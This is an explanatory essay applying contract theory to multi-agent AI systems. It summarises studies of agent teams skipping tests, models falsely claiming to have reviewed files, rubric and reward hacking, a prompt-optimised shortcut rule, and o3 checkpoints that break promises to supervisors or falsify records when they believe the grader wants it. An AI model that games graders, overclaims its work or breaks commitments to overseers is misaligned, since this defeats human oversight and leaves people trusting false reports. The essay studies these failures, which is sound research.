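At a cost of up to 0.15, two agents that both query have no reason to stop. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both are still better off if both query, but each would gain by leaving the work to the other. Above 0.30, both do better with the easy question.

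Sol kept querying 70% to 80% of the time between 0.20 and 0.30, where a self-interested agent would have stopped. It mostly did what would be best if both agents made the same choice. That may be sensible for copies of one model, which probably tend to choose alike, but contract theory treats agents' choices as independent.

At a cost of 0.10, Sol avoided mutual shirking almost completely, and both agents picked correctly in 77.8% of Opus's games. The common assumption that agents settle on the outcome the principal prefers looks reasonable for these two models, but it fails for the others. In Malenfant's main runs at this cost, both agents succeeded in about a fifth of Muse's games, about a fifth of Nemotron's, and none of Fable's.

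Fable's result stands out because it had queried almost every time when its partner was a script. A fixed willingness to sacrifice its own payoff cannot explain both results. At the standard cost, Fable also broke the game's format at some stage in about half of its turns. The game counts a missing final choice as unsafe, so part of its failure came from errors in carrying out the task.

In larger groups, each agent has to be more confident that the others will query. In a ring of ten, the team succeeds only if all ten agents query, so each has to think that every other agent is about 98.8% likely to query. Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% with two agents to 14.7% with ten. Sol's was still 96.0% with ten, and all ten agents succeeded in 68.9% of games, close to the 66.5% expected if each succeeded independently 96% of the time.

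Eight of the fourteen models with downloadable weights never succeeded as a team, often for reasons a bonus could not fix. Gemma-2-2B made the query 77.8% of the time, but a correct warning led to a correct choice in only 9.2% of cases. These figures are from before any training or prompt optimization on the game, both of which changed how some of the models played.

In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), as Malenfant describes it, one language model acted as principal and chose between enforceable incentive contracts, trust and bonuses, while another chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable contracts, and more deliberation brought their behavior closer to the theory's predictions. Deliberation may help a model that has not worked out its payoffs, but Fable had worked them out and still did not act on them.

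### Bonuses that exist only in the prompt

Malenfant gave the models exact payoffs for each action. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) studied looser incentives, first with a simulated agent and then with real models.

The simulated agent was a formula that chose a level of effort between 0 and 1 on each of 3,000 tasks and could claim success when it had failed. Su repeated the simulation 20 times under each of four payment schemes.

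| | Real success | False claims | Value to the principal after costs and payments |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for claiming success | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Bonus with checks | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Checks, choice of model for each task, earned permissions | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

Without checks, the principal paid a bonus of half the value of each task for claims the agent was already making and got no additional work, so the bonus worked like the flat fee from the billing repair. But Su's formula largely assumes this result. It makes the agent's tendency to overclaim depend on how well the principal checks, and it multiplies the reward for effort by the strength of the checks, which is about 0.18 when there are none. The simulation shows what would follow if agents behaved this way, but it is not evidence that language models do.

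Most of the full system's gain also came from its choice of model for each task, not from the bonus. When Su removed that choice, the return on computing costs fell by 79%. Raising or lowering the bonus rate by up to half changed the return by less than 2%.

Su's experiment with real models was much smaller. Two models did 60 short tasks under four conditions, 240 runs in all, and a program checked every answer. Half the prompts were neutral, and the other half added a message that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success." With the cheaper model, the message lowered the success rate from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, with more tokens and a second attempt after a failed check, raised success to 100% at about 4.8 times the cost.

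The message may have had no effect because it put no price on effort and the models had no bonus to earn or job to lose. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the models always succeeded. Only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement.

The real models also overclaimed much less than the formula. Claimed success exceeded real success by at most 1.7 percentage points, whereas Smyth and colleagues found explicit false claims in more than half of the incomplete file reviews they studied. Su's tasks had short answers, which leave little unfinished work to hide. The coder's long repair is closer to Smyth's file reviews, where a reviewer that has opened 30 of 50 files can write a convincing report on all 50.

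### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave models realistic software jobs without any payoffs. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

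In some runs one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager split it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All the agents in a run used the same model, and none had a conflicting goal. The researchers did about 30 runs of each arrangement with each model. In a second job, the program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation.

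| | Shortfall of teams in share of sepsis cases caught | Shortfall of teams in share of reliable articles |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other, so an orchestrator cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's own record or from the team's record on a different job.

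Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviors, the difference shrank to 3.9 points. The researchers randomly assigned each run's arrangement but not these behaviors, so the comparison does not prove that skipped tests caused the gap.

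The explanation is weaker for the news job, where the same comparison reduced the gap only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Teams noticed a harmful result in only 7% of those runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis job.

Many plausible remedies did not reliably help:

- Reviewers checked each module before accepting it. This failed whether the reviewers were specialists, other coders or the manager, and it still failed when the prompt told them to consider the safety of the whole system.
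- The manager told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager.
- A group chat for all nine agents helped in part, mainly with the two most capable models on the sepsis job.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before splitting up the work and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, these teams did about as well as single agents or better with every model. On the news job, they came within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where they stayed 8 points behind. Having a safety lead made testing and fixing more common. The specification raised the share of sepsis cases caught without increasing testing or fixing, probably by making the agents more cautious.

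Contract theory can account for some of this pattern. The eight coders are substitutes in testing the finished program, since one test is enough. Suppose that each coder gains 0.2 if somebody runs the test, and that whoever runs it loses 0.02 by doing so. A coder working alone would always run it. If eight coders cannot coordinate and all reason alike, each runs the test only 28% of the time in equilibrium, and nobody runs it about 7% of the time, compared with 1% for two coders. Naming one coder to run the test solves the problem without extra reward, because that coder knows the others will leave the test to it.

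But the gaps in the experiment were much larger than this, and nobody had told the agents that testing was costly. Srinivasan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: the coders stayed within their assigned modules. That is usually good behavior, since a coder that rewrites other agents' files without permission can cause harm. The study covers only Claude models. Because its two goals conflict by design, it measures which goal a team sacrifices as well as how carefully the team works.

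### Whether subagents have interests of their own

Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should treat multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems when two conditions hold: the subagents know things that the orchestrator does not, and their goals conflict with its goals. Their evidence for conflicting goals comes largely from experiments in which models acted against their developers' wishes, for example when they learned that they were about to be replaced. They also answer three objections:

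- Real agents may not maximize their payoffs. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to optimize objective functions, so the assumption suits models better than it suits people.
- Better technology might let an orchestrator see everything. They reply that monitoring will still be costly, and that without this cost there would be little reason to delegate.
- The remedies economists propose might not work on AI. They reply that a principal can still restrict what its subagents may do, or reward them for costly work.

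The opposing view is that subagents run by one company have no interests of their own, and that their failures come from unclear instructions and poor coordination. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, partly supports this view. As Srinivasan and colleagues summarize it, the study sorts failures into problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. Design problems and missing checks can occur even if every subagent is working toward the project's success.

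An older forum essay written with Tom Davidson, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, raises related doubts. It predicts that AI systems will work by default, without being paid, though it suggests that computing power could replace wages in principal-agent models. It also warns that results in contract theory depend heavily on their assumptions, and that most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The essay is about powerful future systems, but the last point already applies to a coding agent that finds an unexpected way to pass the tests.

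Malenfant's results count against the claim that training makes models into payoff maximizers. Sol and Nemotron maximized the payoff they were offered, but Muse and Fable often did not, even though they understood it. Training a model to optimize one objective evidently does not make it pursue whatever objective a later contract sets, so an orchestrator has to test whether its own model pursues the objective it is given.

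Sol's self-interest came from the prompt, which also supports the view that subagents have no interests of their own. With a query cost of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, Sol never queried, which earned it 0.05 more but left the two agents together 0.70 worse off. A company that runs its own subagents can avoid this conflict by giving each one the whole team reward, since it spends nothing on points. Each subagent would then have a share of 1 in Malenfant's game, well above the boundary at every query cost tested.

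The sepsis teams also fit the coordination view better. Their agents had no conflicting goals, so they did not meet Rauba and colleagues' second condition, yet they did far worse than single agents. Reviews, the remedy closest to monitoring, did not help reliably, while clearly assigning responsibility did. Rauba and colleagues could count that assignment as a restriction on what subagents may do, but their framework would then cover almost any reorganization and predict very little.

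But poor coordination cannot explain everything, because Smyth's reviewers often worked alone and still skipped files they claimed to have read. They behaved like workers who shirk when unobserved, although nobody had offered them a reward for it. Checking the work is useful whatever causes this tendency.

The dispute matters much less when the coder belongs to another firm. That firm keeps what it saves, so its interests differ from the buyer's even if its model has no interests of its own. The model may never know about the contract. None of these experiments tested how a real seller responds to a contract.

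A company can easily test its own coder because it has the logs. It could promise a bonus of 0.2 points for a successful repair in some runs and 0.3 in others, state that careful work deducts 0.1 points and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, and check how carefully the coder worked. A coder that maximizes its payoff will shirk at 0.2 and work carefully at 0.3. If it works carefully at both, it doesn't need the bonus, and if it shirks at both, the company needs a different remedy. The company should run this test in the actual pipeline because behavior can differ between settings. Fable's query rate was 97.9% in the unprofitable cases with a scripted partner and 26.7% at the standard cost in the full game.

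## Training reward as the payment

A company that runs its own coder can reward it during training instead of stating payoffs in each prompt. The coder then brings the resulting habits to every later job.

### How a score becomes a contract

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, makes higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely. Suppose the coder tries the billing repair four times, and the grader gives 1 to the only repair that works and 0 to the rest. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A common method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. These numbers, called advantages, determine how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages each attempt. If all four attempts get the same score, the coder learns nothing from them.

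Careful work spreads because it succeeds more often. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its basic form, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward, which measures how much the two vary together. If a share p of the coder's attempts are careful, this covariance is p(1 − p) × 0.4, where 0.4 is the difference in average reward between careful and careless attempts. The covariance is 0.1 when half the attempts are careful, about 0.004 when one in a hundred is, and zero when none are.

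The grading rule is therefore the contract, and effort that doesn't affect anything the grader checks earns no reward. The table matches the terms of the basic model to their counterparts in training.

| Basic model | Training |
| :- | :- |
| Payment for each outcome | Score, compared with other attempts at the same task |
| Outcome the orchestrator sees | Whatever the grader checks |
| Cost of effort | Zero, unless the score includes a charge for tokens |
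| Best response | Behavior that scores above average becomes more common |
| Limited liability | Does not apply, since a below-average score acts as a fine |
| Rent | Costs the developer nothing |

### Where the comparison fails

A seller can refuse a contract, but a model in training cannot, so the developer does not have to make the job worth accepting. If the score does not penalize token use, any reward for success favors careful work. The bonus needs to reach 0.25 only if the score deducts 0.1 for the extra effort.

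A model has no incentive to save tokens unless its training reward includes a deduction for using them. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator with one reward for success and another for keeping costs below those of alternative plans. When they removed the cost reward, token costs rose by 24% to 82%, depending on the kind of task, and success rates fell slightly.

A model may not value reward. In contract theory, a coder works for a bonus because they want it, whereas training can instill a habit in a model that has no concept of reward. This can be an advantage, since a habit of careful work may continue after grading stops.

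Contracts can also motivate actions that an agent has never taken, because the agent can work out the payment, whereas training can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied games in which a familiar tool usually works and the agent must decide when to switch to another. Training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player. But when switching was rarely the right move, training made the model favor the familiar tool even more, and it did worse than before. A coder that almost never runs the slow tests may likewise fail to learn that they help.

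Training can also spread habits that nobody rewarded. In a simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* tracked a trait that had no effect on the score but tended to accompany good answers, and the trait changed as the Price equation predicted. If the coder's careful attempts happened to end with confident summaries, training would encourage those summaries too.

### Effort moves to what the grader measures

Most jobs have several parts, and a grader rarely measures all of them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for employees. Rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest, so their model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

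*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI training. Suppose the coder divides one unit of effort between passing the tests, which the grader measures, and making the code easy to maintain, which it doesn't measure. The quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the developer's value is the sum of the two qualities. An even split gives the highest value, about 1.41.

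In Wang and Huang's model, the coder's behavior depends partly on the score and partly on what the developer wants. If λ is the influence of the score and r is the reward for passing the tests, the coder acts as if the tests were worth λr + (1 − λ) and maintainability 1 − λ. When test performance and maintainability each grow as the square root of the effort spent on them, the coder divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights.

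| Influence of the score (λ) | Reward for tests (r) | Effort on tests | Effort on maintainability | Total value |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 94% | 6% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The zero reward in the top row is equivalent to a fixed wage. It does best here only because the coder always uses its whole unit of effort. A real coder might do less without a reward, and the developer would have to weigh the lost effort against the better balance.

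Wang and Huang prove that the coder neglects the unmeasured part whenever the score has any influence. They also define a distortion index for each quality, which is the weight the model gives it divided by the weight the developer gives it. A developer can estimate the index before releasing a model by calculating how its own reward model responds to each quality. For example, if the reward model overvalues pleasing the user relative to accuracy, the index predicts flattery.

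The paper treats an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and one below 1 as a sign of too little. But when total effort is fixed, only the comparison between indexes matters. If r and λ are both 0.5, the index for tests is 0.75, yet the coder still spends 69% of its effort on them.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination as well as alone. If every pair can interact, there are 55 tools and pairs to check with ten tools and 210 with twenty. A developer that wrote three checks per tool would cover 55% of them with ten tools and 29% with twenty. This assumes that every interaction needs its own check, but a test of the finished repair covers many at once, so coverage may fall more slowly where the final result is easy to test.

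Experiments with rubrics (checklists that a judge model uses to score answers) show the same kind of distortion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model had met the rubric's criteria but did worse on qualities the rubric left out. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because the rubric would still omit those qualities.

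Adding up criteria also lets minor ones make up for a failure on the most important one. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points if the repair works and 1 point for each of five style criteria. A broken repair with perfect style scores 5 out of 8, the same as a working repair with three style faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how models learn to exploit this in training, and considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores a random selection of the criteria each time, much as an orchestrator might inspect work at random. This makes a fixed rubric harder to game, but it cannot reward a quality the rubric leaves out.

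### Credit for a team result

When several subagents produce one result, the simplest reward is to give each one the team's whole score, which is possible because there is no fixed budget of points to divide. The problem is that each subagent's score then also depends on what the others did.

Suppose ten searchers each look up a different fact, and the grader counts how many facts they find. A careful searcher finds its fact 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. Under a shared reward, each searcher's score is the total for all ten. One searcher's care raises that total by 0.4 on average, but the other nine searchers' results change it too. A difference reward subtracts what the team would have scored without the searcher, which leaves 1 if it found its fact and 0 if it did not. Care still adds 0.4 on average, but if the searchers' results vary equally and independently, the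 variance is a tenth as large, so training needs about a tenth as many attempts to tell careful work from careless work.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes such signals as removing the variation that teammates cause without changing the average direction of learning. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses one to train language models. It compares the team's result with its result without one agent, so an agent that adds nothing to a strong partner's work receives no reward.

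The subtraction in a difference reward can also add noise. Suppose two careful coders each attempt a repair, and one working repair is enough. At least one works 99% of the time, so the shared reward hardly varies. A coder receives the difference reward only when its repair works and the other's fails, which happens 9% of the time. The difference reward's variance is about eight times the shared reward's, although a coder's care raises the average of either reward by the same 0.04.

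In a pipeline where nothing works without the searcher, the searcher's difference reward equals the team's reward. When the searcher and the coder both work carefully, 19% of repairs still fail, and the searcher's notes were right in nearly half of those failures. In those cases, training discourages good notes. This effect averages out over many attempts, but it slows learning.

### Training orchestrators and subagents together

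One way to avoid penalizing good reports when the team fails is to grade each subagent's report. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a model that served as both orchestrator and subagents on hard web-research questions. The orchestrator always received the team's advantage. A judge that knew the correct answer labeled each subagent's report helpful, harmful or neutral. Helpful reports could not lose credit when the team failed, and harmful ones could not gain credit when it succeeded. Reports that were neutral, or that the judge was unsure about, received the team's advantage unchanged.

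Wu and colleagues compared this method with two others on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. All three methods started from the same model. When subagents work in parallel, the step counts in the table include only the longest branch.

| Training | Correct answers | Steps per question | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting model | 72.50% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
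| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both, shared reward | 71.00% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Both, reports judged | 73.49% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Under the shared reward, subagents wrote fewer helpful reports than before training. Judging the reports reversed the decline and shortened the work considerably, even though the reward did not penalize steps. Accuracy rose only one percentage point over the starting model, which could be chance on a benchmark of 1,266 questions. The method also needs questions with known answers.

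Liu and colleagues trained only the orchestrator, but their method for assigning credit is similar to a difference reward. They returned to a point partway through a task, had the orchestrator choose a different plan, and reran the rest. Because the alternatives shared the same history, differences in their results were better evidence about the plan. With independent runs instead, the orchestrator achieved only 62% to 74% as much success per token.

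A flaw in the training formula can also make a subagent lazy. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a planner and a reasoner that take turns on mathematics problems and share one reward. During training, the reasoner increasingly summarized or copied the planner's messages. Hiding the reasoner's messages had less and less effect on the next step, and the pair's score on 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

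Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to a formula that divides each attempt's credit by its number of turns. If a three-turn and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight, so the formula implicitly penalizes extra turns. They say the same bias holds when attempts fail, but under the formula they give, a short failure would be discouraged more strongly than a long one. Removing the division helped only partly. The score reached 78.4% after the team added credit for each step's influence on later steps and a reward for well-judged restarts.

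Few systems of this kind are public. Zhang (2026) surveys 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with up to 100 subagents, as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The survey found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. It also describes rewards for finishing faster through parallel work. Wu and colleagues point out that redundant subagents raise the measured speedup, so these rewards need care.

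### A shortcut that paid better than the work

In Malenfant's game, each agent can pay to find out which option is unsafe for its partner. The game shows what happens when a model is optimized for a score that doesn't reflect how the team succeeded. Malenfant used GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. The model reads a batch of its own attempts and their scores, then proposes new instructions.

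For Muse Spark 1.1, GEPA raised the rate at which both agents chose correctly from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In three separate runs, Muse arrived at the same rule: assume the option with the highest visible value is unsafe, as it always is in the standard game, and pick the next highest.

The game's score favored this shortcut. Two agents that query and choose correctly earn 0.55 each, while two that answer the easy question and still choose correctly earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 each, because neither loses points for a query and both gain points for the easy question.

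Malenfant then changed which options were unsafe without changing the instructions. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under its original instructions. When the lowest-valued option was always unsafe, its success rate fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original instructions.

A developer could not have foreseen the problem from success rates alone. GEPA also produced three sets of instructions for Claude Opus 4.8, all with perfect scores in the standard game. One set led the agents to query every time and still worked perfectly after both changes. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed as Muse did.

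Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, builds four versions of each training case that look identical but have different unsafe options. A rule based on visible values must fail in at least one version, and CREDIT scores the instructions by their worst result. It also replays the game without the query to measure the query's effect on the score. If both agents query, the average score is 0.55. If one skips its query and the partner then chooses wrongly, the average is 0.20, so the query added 0.35. If the partner would have chosen correctly anyway, the average without the query is 0.775, so the query lowered the score by 0.225. An agent gets extra credit only if it queries in all four versions and the query raises the score in every one.

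CREDIT also trains the steps separately before combining them. The agents first learn to query, then to pass on the answer, then to act on a warning. This matters because an agent gets no benefit from a query if its partner ignores the result.

| Model and method | Standard game | Unsafe option unrelated to value | Lowest value unsafe |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Muse, GEPA | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Muse, CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
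| Opus, CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4B, CREDIT | 26.0% | 40.6% | 47.9% |

Smaller models still had trouble acting on warnings. OLMo-7B, for example, queried 99% of the time after CREDIT but succeeded in only 42.2% of standard games.

CREDIT's agents also keep querying when they don't need to. In the version where the lowest-valued option is unsafe, an agent can choose correctly without querying by picking the highest value. Opus still queried every time there, and no query improved the result. CREDIT needs a developer who can create cases that look identical but have different answers, which is easier in a designed game than in a billing repair.

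### Models that learn to please the grader

Muse's shortcut was specific to one game. Training could also teach a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

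The team therefore changed models' beliefs about who wanted what. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying, for example, that graders preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If each copy used the style that its documents said graders preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences over those of OpenAI's leaders.

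Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The models' choice of side changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders. Of the four tests the team examined most closely, two showed a clear rise in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

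In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader wants the task finished | Broke promise, grader wants honesty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leaders had the opposite preference in the documents. The late version was therefore honest mostly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, gave a similar pattern. These results come from versions of o3 partway through training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

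Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had built to please a known party. It correctly identified the party for the models that favored graders or OpenAI's leaders, but it was unreliable for the one that favored users. It also measured a strong effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted that model's behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

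*Physics of RL* suggests that training might favor reward-seeking because thinking about the grader can help on every task, while a trick for one kind of task earns reward only there. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks are varied enough. This is a hypothesis about real models, but Redwood Research says in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that current systems already play down problems and write code that handles only the test cases in order to score well.

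A reward-seeking coder would be more like the agent in contract theory than a coder with fixed habits, because it would change its work when it believed the grading had changed. Good checks would therefore motivate it, but it would also look for weaknesses in them and have little reason to be careful on a job it thought nobody would grade.
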